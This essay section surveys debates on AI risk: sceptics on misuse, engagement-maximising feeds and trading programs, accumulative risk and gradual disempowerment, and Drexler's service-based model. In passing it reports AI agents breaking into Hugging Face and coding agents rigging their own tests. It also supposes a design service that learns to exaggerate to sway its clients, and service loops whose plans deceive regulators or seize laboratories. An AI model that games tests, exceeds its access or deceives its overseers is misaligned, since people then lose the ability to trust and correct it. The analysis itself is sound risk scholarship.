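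Sceptics therefore need a separate answer about misuse. Some think misuse is the main danger. Others think society can defend against it without restricting AI models, that AI adds little to what attackers already have, or that companies exaggerate what their models can do. Several hold more than one of these views.

### Misuse as the main danger

Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), worries about what he calls mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has many users and growing access to other software. He thinks the ability to do harm depends less on intelligence than on power, which often depends on access. He writes that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could in principle destroy the world. In his worst case, terrorists use language models in ways that lead to a nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than covid-19. He thinks this could kill many people, though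 perhaps not everyone.

If access matters this much, catastrophic misuse wouldn't require an AI with superhuman skill in anything, so even the narrow-skill claim is too strong. But Marcus doesn't explain how better propaganda from an unreliable chatbot would help terrorists start a nuclear war. Unreliability also limits misuse to some extent, since attackers have to check the model's output, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

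Marcus says present and future risks are "not an either/or situation", and he doesn't consider superintelligence a distraction. He treats language models as a dress rehearsal for systems that may be harder to control.

The technology journalist Carl Franzen is more dismissive of the fear that AI itself will wipe out humanity. His *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) responds to alarm that began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could fight back with equally powerful AI if it did attack. He is more afraid that people will train AI for destructive missions and use it against one another.

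Franzen's belief that a superintelligent AI would value humanity too much to exterminate it is hard to combine with his fear of misuse, unless the misused AI is well short of superintelligence. An AI with those values would presumably also refuse an order to kill a million people, so attackers would need one that was skilled but obedient. If people could train even a very powerful AI to be destructive, its intelligence would offer little protection. Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which keeps its goal however intelligent it becomes, is another reason to doubt Franzen's reassurance. But Franzen's fear of misuse doesn't depend on that reassurance, and it fits the claim that catastrophe requires only narrow superhuman skill.

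### Why a model can't tell who is asking

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed sceptical account of misuse. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but remained under human control. They doubt that a misaligned agent would get far, because organisations test a system on minor work before they trust it with important decisions. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail such a test, and its owner would shut it down.

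That argument doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker wants the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that misuse is a real danger but don't think the model is the right place to stop it. Whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password or install malicious software. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks out employees of a company, asks a model to write each of them a persuasive message, and uses the passwords they give away. Each step on its own has innocent uses, and only the attacker's program connects them. A model that receives one request for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief.

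*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an earlier AI Snake Oil essay, adds that the malicious part of a phishing email is usually the linked web page or the attachment, which the model never receives. To be sure of never helping with phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, most of an aspiring bioterrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work, so a perfectly safe model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist. The essay cites research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

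A company could give the model more context, such as the user's search history. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, and would give thieves more personal data to steal.

Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. After a request, the odds that the user is an attacker are

prior odds × P(request | attacker) / P(request | ordinary user).

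If attackers and ordinary users are equally likely to send the request, the fraction is 1 and the request provides no evidence about who sent it. But small differences compound over many requests. Suppose the prior odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send each request. After one request the odds are 2 to 100,000, but after 20 independent requests they are about 10 to 1.

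Kapoor and Narayanan think it is much easier to review an account's whole history than to judge each request as it arrives. Attackers can avoid such a review by splitting the work among many accounts or running an open model on their own computers.

These sceptics partly acknowledge the limits of their argument. They want models to refuse a few things that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, and they agree that refusals slow down casual attackers. They also accept the trade-off of a model refusing all requests for nude images, even though it can't tell whether the person shown has consented. Such a refusal blocks much less legitimate use than refusing to write emails would.

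By the same reasoning, a model could refuse to help anyone with the most dangerous parts of virology, because few people need that help. A company could make exceptions for researchers whose identities it has checked. A determined attacker might still break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, but the case against refusals is much weaker for advanced virology than for email.

### Defences outside the model

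Kapoor and Narayanan would put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop phishing. Sellers of DNA and laboratory equipment can check their customers and orders. Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers do, and Google has already added language models to its tools for testing open-source software. These defences work whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none.

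Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* also recommends focusing on the effects of misuse. It describes safeguards on company-hosted models as modestly effective, but sophisticated users can switch to open models that lack them.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their strategy resilience, which means preparing so that attacks succeed less often and do less damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce, since the methods for building AI are widely known and the cost of training keeps falling. They also argue that a single leak could defeat it. If only a few companies can build models, many products will share the same weaknesses, just as many computers in the 2000s shared the Microsoft Windows flaws that worms exploited.

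A weakness of resilience is that it lets some attacks through. An email filter that stops 99 percent of phishing prevents most of the harm, because the attacks are separate and most are small. Checks on DNA orders that stopped 99 percent of attempts to make a pandemic virus would also be valuable, but a single attempt that got through could kill millions. Society therefore also needs defences that work after a virus is released, such as rapid detection and vaccines.

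### Whether defences can arrive in time

Suppose a defence takes D months to install, and attackers get a dangerous skill L months after defenders learn of it. If D is larger than L, people are exposed for

D − L months.

Open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, so defenders might have a six-month head start. A software company that can protect itself in two months is never exposed, while a hospital that needs three years to replace its equipment is exposed for 30 months. Faster AI progress can shorten the head start, but it does little to shorten the time defenders need when budgets and purchasing rules cause the delay. If governments or companies restricted wide access for another six months, the hospital's exposure would fall to 24 months, provided it used the extra time to replace its equipment.

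Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Derek Thompson, a journalist who thinks AI's dangers are unusual enough for governments to block some products. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They also say that limiting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

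Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose stronger restrictions. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. To keep dangerous skills from spreading, governments would have to control open models and perhaps research too. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

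Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience plan needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Governments have so far handled these badly, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US record as underwhelming. They reply that the US should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. This is sensible advice, but unfunded programmes don't protect hospitals, and better policymaking may take much longer than six months.

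### How much AI adds to what attackers have

*AI safety is not a model property* recommends judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technology. Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators had used this approach to study open models and found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a substantial one for sexual images made without consent.

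Some sceptics go further and say that AI adds little to the most serious threats. Kapoor and Narayanan write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online. LeCun argued similarly on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. He said a language model gives a would-be weapon maker little that a search engine and a library don't, and that having instructions is very different from being able to build the weapon.

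The second part of LeCun's argument has held up better than the first. Novices with AI did far better on written biology tasks than novices with only the internet, but they had no clear advantage in the largest laboratory trial.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something goes wrong. Attackers could download these tools for free, but defenders used them too, and software became safer. In this case, narrow superhuman skill didn't lead to catastrophe. But the older tools are an imperfect guide to how models such as Claude Mythos Preview will affect security, because these models can also exploit the flaws they find and carry out much of an attack inside a network.

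Marginal risk can also mislead if the baseline rises with each release. If each of ten successive models adds 10 percent to the risk left by the one before, no single release looks important, but together they make the risk 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Comparing a new model with existing ones is the right way to decide whether to release it, since withholding it wouldn't remove the others. But a government deciding how much to spend on defence should compare today's risk with the risk before any of these models existed.

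### Whether companies exaggerate

LeCun has also questioned the evidence. After Anthropic reported the 2025 espionage campaign, he told an alarmed US senator that people were using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. A company's commercial motive is a good reason to check its reports, but it doesn't show that they are false. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested Anthropic's models itself and also found that their hacking skills were growing.

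Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues gave a more specific critique in May 2026, after Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long. Google also didn't define what it counted as human intervention or release the code, and the agents could have copied one of the many student operating systems available online.

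These are serious objections to the claim that the agents worked alone, but they matter less for misuse. A skilled attacker might be willing to write a prompt of several thousand lines and restart agents that got stuck. If a company understates how much people helped its AI, the AI is less autonomous than advertised, but people working with it may still achieve just as much.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that companies exaggerate the path to superintelligence. He says Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build it and that many key inventions are still missing, and he thinks their belief in it makes them reckless. In his account, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026 because the company, pursuing a high score on a hacking test, had given ordinary agents dangerous features, removed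 restrictions and contained them badly. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such behaviour.

Newport's doubts about superintelligence don't support that upper limit on the harm. He points out that AI systems with little connection to language models already beat people at games and do prize-winning work on proteins, so he accepts that narrow skill can be extraordinary. His argument is also about careless developers, not what a hostile government could do with the same hacking skill.

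Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* judged models like GPT-3 most likely safe to scale up, but it also argued that an AI could be dangerous even if it couldn't write poetry or fold clothes, as long as it could plan and do the other things needed to compete for resources. This counts against the view that a dangerous AI must be fully general, but not against the view that it must be an agent.

### How the sceptics' views have changed

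Marcus has become more worried while keeping his main argument. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he said he wasn't that concerned about extinction, at least for now, because the scenarios weren't concrete. By December 2025 he was saying that "you can't really align" language models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reports that Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products in 2026.

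In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* (June 2026), Newport complained that AI companies solemnly described the harm their models would cause while acting helpless to prevent it. By September he wanted someone outside the companies to stop them, and suggested that Congress might act. He still didn't believe in superintelligence, but he changed his mind about intervention because Anthropic employees had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people.

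Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their assessment of both agents and hacking. In 2024 they wrote that the more ambitious agent products had failed so far, but by May 2026 they saw growing evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In 2025 they thought that automated searches for flaws tended to favour defenders. A year later they warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, at least for a time.

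AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including the claim that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the critique mostly talked past them. They think many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in institutions and the physical world, so it couldn't remove those limits by improving its own design. They added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly.

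That reply works better for jobs than for misuse. They wrote in 2026 that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt AI, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. A breakthrough in hacking or virology could shift the balance between attackers and defenders before any organisation had adopted the new model. Even in 2025, their opposition to restrictions on AI that finds software flaws depended on that balance staying the same.

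## How simple-goal algorithms cause harm at scale

A simple-goal algorithm is designed to increase one fixed measure, such as clicks or profit, and its owner usually just wants to improve the business. It can still cause harm because that measure differs from what people need, and the harm can be large because the software acts very fast or on very many people. If such software could cause a catastrophe, neither general ability nor a malicious user would be necessary.

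### How a feed chooses posts

The algorithm that ranks posts on a social network repeats four steps:

1. It collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network.
2. It predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it or share it.
3. It combines these predictions into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores.
4. It records what the user does and uses the record to improve its predictions.

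X, formerly Twitter, describes its own feed this way. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the version X published in January 2026 replaced hand-written rules with predictions from a model related to the chatbot Grok. The score of post i is

S(i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(k | i),

where k is a kind of engagement, P(k | i) is the predicted chance that the user responds to the post in that way, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that response. The formula has no term for whether the user is glad to have seen the post.

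Suppose a like is worth 1 point, a reply is worth 5, and the feed has room for two of these three posts. The last column shows how the user rates each post on reflection.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's news | 30% | 2% | 0.40 | 8 |
| A clear explanation of a new tax | 20% | 1% | 0.25 | 9 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 10% | 12% | 0.70 | 2 |

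The feed shows the insult and the friend's news, which have a total score of 1.10 and an average rating of 5. The user would have chosen the friend's news and the explanation, with a total score of 0.65 and an average rating of 8.5. The company gets 69 percent more engagement from posts that the user rates 41 percent lower. If the user replies to object to the insult, the algorithm counts the reply as a success and ranks similar posts higher. It gets no feedback on the explanation, because the user never saw it.

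Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on Twitter. They asked 806 users about the ten posts the algorithm ranked highest and the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. The posts the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the reader's political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed.

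### Whether feeds change their users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm that maximises clicks will change people as well as cater to them, because it can get more clicks from people whose behaviour is easier to predict. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

Whether the algorithm has an incentive to change its users depends on how far ahead it optimises. Suppose an extreme post earns 0.1 fewer clicks today but changes the user in a way that adds 0.01 clicks a day for the next 100 days. An algorithm that maximises clicks over several months will show the post, because it gains 0.9 clicks overall, but one that maximises only the next response will not. The short-term algorithm can still change people, but only as a side effect. The long-term one is slightly closer to an agent, though it needs no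 concept of politics.

Field experiments have found much smaller effects on attitudes than this argument might suggest. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One reduced posts from like-minded sources, the other reduced reshared posts, and neither made people's opinions less polarised. A third experiment replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed and also found no political effect.

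*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a set of questions about policy and current events, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused.

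Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. PsyPost reports that co-author Widmer considers the effects on opinions small but notes that they appeared in only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years.

Changing how the algorithm ranks posts can also reduce hostility between parties. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly gave 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. On the study's full index of hostility,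 however, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations.

Feed ranking can influence political attitudes, but the measured effects are small. Experiments on individual users may miss what happens when everyone's feed changes, since politicians and journalists would then write for a different algorithm. These experiments also focused on attitudes, so they don't directly test Russell's proposal that algorithms make people more predictable.

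### Trading programs

Trading programs have caused losses that are much easier to measure. On 6 May 2010 an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours.

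During the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones share index fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and most prices soon recovered. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market with orders he intended to cancel, but experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

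On 1 August 2012, a software error with no attacker involved cost the American trading firm Knight Capital far more than it could afford. The firm had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and a reused setting activated old code on the eighth. The old code no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it made about four million trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm about $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then ran the old code too. Investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

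### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software can do harm even when it works as its owner intends. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in 2020 in which simple learning programs competed to sell similar products. Each program tried different prices and learned which earned the most profit. The programs could see one another's past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and his colleagues measured the outcome as

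Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit, πᴺ the profit under normal competition and πᴹ the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion, and it typically came out between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The programs had in effect learned to punish competition.

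The simulated markets were simple, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins rose by about 9 percent on average at stations that adopted the software, but stations without local competitors gained nothing. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did.

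The increase began about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the programs slowly learned to avoid price wars. The evidence is indirect, but if the programs had only made ordinary improvements in pricing, the stations without competitors would probably have benefited too.

### What would turn such losses into a catastrophe

The programs in these cases had no broad understanding and no aims beyond a narrow task, so harm at scale doesn't require a general agent. But none of the harm came close to a catastrophe. Markets recovered, regulators can act against high prices, and Knight's loss fell mainly on its owners. The political effects of feeds may last longer, but they are small.

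Speed could make such harm much worse. The damage is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes people to stop it. If Knight's staff had stopped the program after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million. A faster program could do the same damage before anyone noticed.

Connections between systems could also spread a failure. Suppose each failure causes R others on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to an expected total of

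1 / (1 − R)

failures, including the first. That is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R stays above 1, the failures can keep spreading until few vulnerable systems remain. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that AI could therefore make accidents worse overall even if it made fewer mistakes than people do, because one failure could bring down an entire interconnected system. Automatic pauses in trading reduce R, but hospitals and water systems can't stop work for long while engineers find a fault.

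The harm a simple program can do may depend mostly on what it controls. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the system had been able to launch missiles by itself, a program with a single simple task could have killed millions of people. Software could cause this kind of catastrophe without generality or agency, but only if people first gave it control of the weapons.

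### Risk that accumulates

Slow harm can also become large if people don't notice it or can't agree to stop it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" if it comes from an abrupt event, usually the act of a superintelligent AI, and "accumulative" if it comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In the decisive case, one AI reaches nearly all critical infrastructure and keeps pushing events towards its own goal, whereas in the accumulative case, many AI systems each affect part of society and the effects reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2035 in which fake videos, surveillance, insecure household devices and unstable markets have destroyed much of the trust between people. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, which leads to financial collapse, riots and finally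 wars.

In this scenario, someone malicious would presumably still have to direct the cyberattack. But ordinary simple-goal algorithms could make society less able to recover from it. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, they could lower Q, the chance of avoiding an existential outcome after a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a fall in Q from 99 to 90 percent would raise the existential risk from this route from 0.1 to 1 percent.

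Bales suggests several ways they might lower Q. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, constant emergencies could exhaust governments, and disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what to do. Wealthy people might protect themselves from the damage and so have little reason to fix it. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He also acknowledges that harms can offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation.

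One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites the covid-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their society deteriorating usually organise, protest or demand new laws, which could slow or reverse the decline. But Jedlička also warns that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict, much as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

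### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could permanently lose control without a sudden shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US economic output pays for labour, and workers spend much of their income on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how destructive it can be.

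AI could remove these limits by doing the work more cheaply. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue. Solving one problem could make another worse. For example, if the state paid everyone an income, people could survive without jobs, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

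Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose all influence over their future, and perhaps become unable to afford food or energy. This could happen even if no AI sought power and each one correctly pursued the limited goal its users had set. Bales describes a similar danger from goals that are easy to measure, such as economic output. A country could maximise output through industries whose pollution leaves its people worse off.

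*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people could lose their wages without losing control. Humans would still own the companies and computers, so they would receive the profits, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Most people might lose influence, but a small group of owners and politicians would keep theirs. If their AI was truthful and aligned with them, it would warn them before they lost control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

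This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but people who own nothing can take little comfort from it. Even owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Leaders might also ignore a warning if they thought slowing down would let a rival win. Still, a gradual process gives people more time to respond than a sudden takeover would, and they could use AI to help.

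Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models when humans would benefit from trade with an AI that doesn't care about them. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help, x̄ the share of resources needed to sustain human labour and institutions, and xₕ the share humans need to be as well off as before AI. Both sides can gain from trade only if

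θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

In Mohseni's model, xₕ is 0.1 if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. If x̄ is 0.2, both sides can gain as long as θ is below 0.8. The AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce with given resources, does not appear in this condition. An extremely capable AI would have reason to trade with people if it still needed them, while a less capable one might not if it could manage alone.

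The model treats the AI as a party with preferences, which a simple-goal algorithm is not. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it, and everyone else could lose bargaining power to them. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will become less dependent on people as it improves. To become fully independent, AI would have to do all the work people now do, including making its own chips and maintaining its power supply. A feed-ranking algorithm or a trading program can't do that, so gradual disempowerment requires broad ability across the economy, even if no single system has all of it.

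## How narrow services could add up to general capability

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many task-focused programs could together do everything people expect of a general AI, including improving AI, without any one of them being a general agent. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, and uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program.

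### How the services become comprehensive

Drexler begins with AI research itself, which consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. His argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
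3. Advances in AI will therefore automate and speed up those parts as well.

The first step is an assumption that a sceptic like Mitchell, who doubts that progress on narrow tasks leads towards general intelligence, wouldn't accept. If it is true, advances in AI lead to further advances without any program having to rewrite its own code. Researchers use today's tools to build better ones, as some did in 2017 when they used AI to search for better neural networks.

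The collection can cover every task because it includes a service that develops new ones. When a client asks for something new, that service combines existing systems or trains another one. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model therefore means much the same as "general" in AGI.

He also suggests how a request could find the right service. Software could represent each task and each service as a vector, a long list of numbers, arranged so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness between a task *q* and a service *k* is

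cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ × ‖k‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The retailer Alibaba used a similar method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. If no service is close enough to the task, the request goes to a development service, which takes longer and costs more.

A service can have broad knowledge and still do only one task. Drexler's favourite example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. A superhuman translator might have all that knowledge, but it would only translate text.

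### Designing a spacecraft

Drexler mentions spacecraft as one thing people might want AI to design, and describes how services could divide up engineering design in general. The table applies his scheme to a probe sent to one of Jupiter's moons.

| Service | Its task | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Discuss the mission and produce an outline | Where to go and what to measure |
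| Specification | Turn the outline into limits on mass, cost, power and radiation | Which limits can give way |
| Design | Generate candidates, simulate them and score them against the limits | Which trade-offs they prefer among the best candidates |
| Criticism | Search the candidates for faults and side effects | Which risks are acceptable |
| Testing | Compare a prototype's behaviour with the simulation | Whether to launch |

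The design service would itself call on narrower ones, since the methods for designing a computer chip have little in common with those for a fuel tank. Each service finishes when it delivers its output, and a separate development service uses the results of past missions to improve the next version. In Drexler's view, consulting people doesn't delay the work, because finding out what they want is part of designing anything.

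A design service might still mislead clients into choosing the design it favours. Its incentive to do this depends on how developers score it. Suppose a design is worth 10 if people build it. They accept it half the time if the service describes it honestly and 90 percent of the time if the service exaggerates. If the service is scored on actual results, its expected score is 5 for honesty (0.5 × 10) and 9 for exaggeration (0.9 × 10), so it learns to exaggerate. Drexler would instead score it on the value of the design *given that* people build it. Both descriptions then score 10, and exaggeration gains nothing. He admits that competition could undermine this approach, because a company that judges its adviser by sales will end up with the most persuasive one.

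### Why bounded tasks might not lead to power-seeking

The orthogonality thesis is usually cited to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Drexler points out that its goals could equally be limited in scope. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent wouldn't give it one. Instrumental convergence applies to goals that concern the future, because money and survival help only if there is time to use them.

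Consider a system that could spend ten hours acquiring a second computer and then work twice as fast. If its job takes T hours on one computer, the detour saves time only if

10 + T/2 < T,

or when T is more than 20. With an eight-hour job, the system would do better to start work. But with a 1,000-hour job it would finish in 510 hours, so a deadline alone doesn't remove the incentive to gather resources. Designing a spacecraft could easily be a job of that size.

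In addition to deadlines, Drexler therefore wants developers to break large jobs into smaller ones and to penalise systems for using extra resources or causing side effects. Under those conditions, he argues, stronger optimisation makes a system narrower, just as making a racing car faster doesn't make it better at carrying passengers. He expects that the parts of an efficient AI development system would have no spare time to spend on plans for world domination.

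This works only if developers can measure the things they want to penalise. The coding agents that rigged their own tests had bounded tasks, and apparently so did the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Both cases show that limiting a system's goal doesn't limit how the system pursues it, though neither involved a plan to take over anything.

Drexler also denies that a collection of services must behave like one large agent. Services can compete for the same job or look for mistakes in each other's work, and a client can consult one without the other. Their separate goals needn't combine into a single goal for the whole collection. That is logically correct, but it doesn't rule out their combining. Services that share an owner and a profit target might cooperate very closely.

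A system made of separate services is easier to monitor. Drexler imagines one that organises food production. Requests to cooking and delivery services would be unsurprising, but a request to a service that can synthesise nerve poisons would raise an alarm, even if nobody could read the system's internal calculations. In later comments, Drexler concedes that people may not understand the messages that pass between components, even those in ordinary language. Other AI systems could perhaps explain them, but he thinks depending on that would be unwise. He considers it more important for people to understand a proposal than the process that produced it.

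### Why anyone would build a general agent

Drexler claims that general agents offer "no compelling value". Customers want a car that drives itself or a patient who recovers, and if services can provide these, it doesn't matter to customers whether a general agent could too. Such an agent would need all the same abilities, and its developers would also have to fit them into one autonomous system, which makes the engineering harder and faults more difficult to find. With separate services, developers can test each part alone, compare rival versions and reuse the ones that work.

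He thinks general agents will probably be built "unless actively prevented", because so many people dream of building them. He claims only that the practical incentive to do so is weak. Critics who expect economic pressure to turn tools into agents disagree.

### The dangers Drexler accepts

Drexler writes that the model "brings ample risks". The most direct is that services able to build any kind of AI could build a dangerous general agent. He thinks such agents could pose an existential risk if people failed to direct or constrain them. Services would also give malicious people more powerful tools, although defenders could use them too. Companies could use services to make products that please people while harming them, as some addictive games already do.

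Interactions between services might also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler says there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems, or between safe services and unsafe general agents. His most worrying example is a learning system with full access to the internet and instructions to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then crash a power grid to make sure they do. Such a system has a simple goal but far more reach than a trading program, and other services could supply any skills it lacked.

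Services that each look harmless could pursue a long-term goal when connected in a loop. Suppose one service takes an hour to write a plan, another carries out the next step, and a third reports the result to the first, which then revises the plan. No service has a task longer than an hour, but the loop can pursue a goal for years. If someone asks it to cure cancer, the plan might include deceiving regulators or seizing laboratories, because those steps would help. The power-seeking would then be in the plan rather than in any of the services, which is an improvement if people read the plan before it is carried out. But someone in a hurry could remove that review.

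Drexler hopes that services will be available before general agents, so that defenders can use the time to prepare. But anyone with a planning service and an execution service could connect them immediately, and might do so because acting first could bring great power. Drexler expected a delay partly because many people believed that general agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. If connecting existing services is enough to make one, there may be hardly any delay.

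### Whether one general learner beats many specialists

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler at length, argues in *Comments on CAIS* that it faces a dilemma because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

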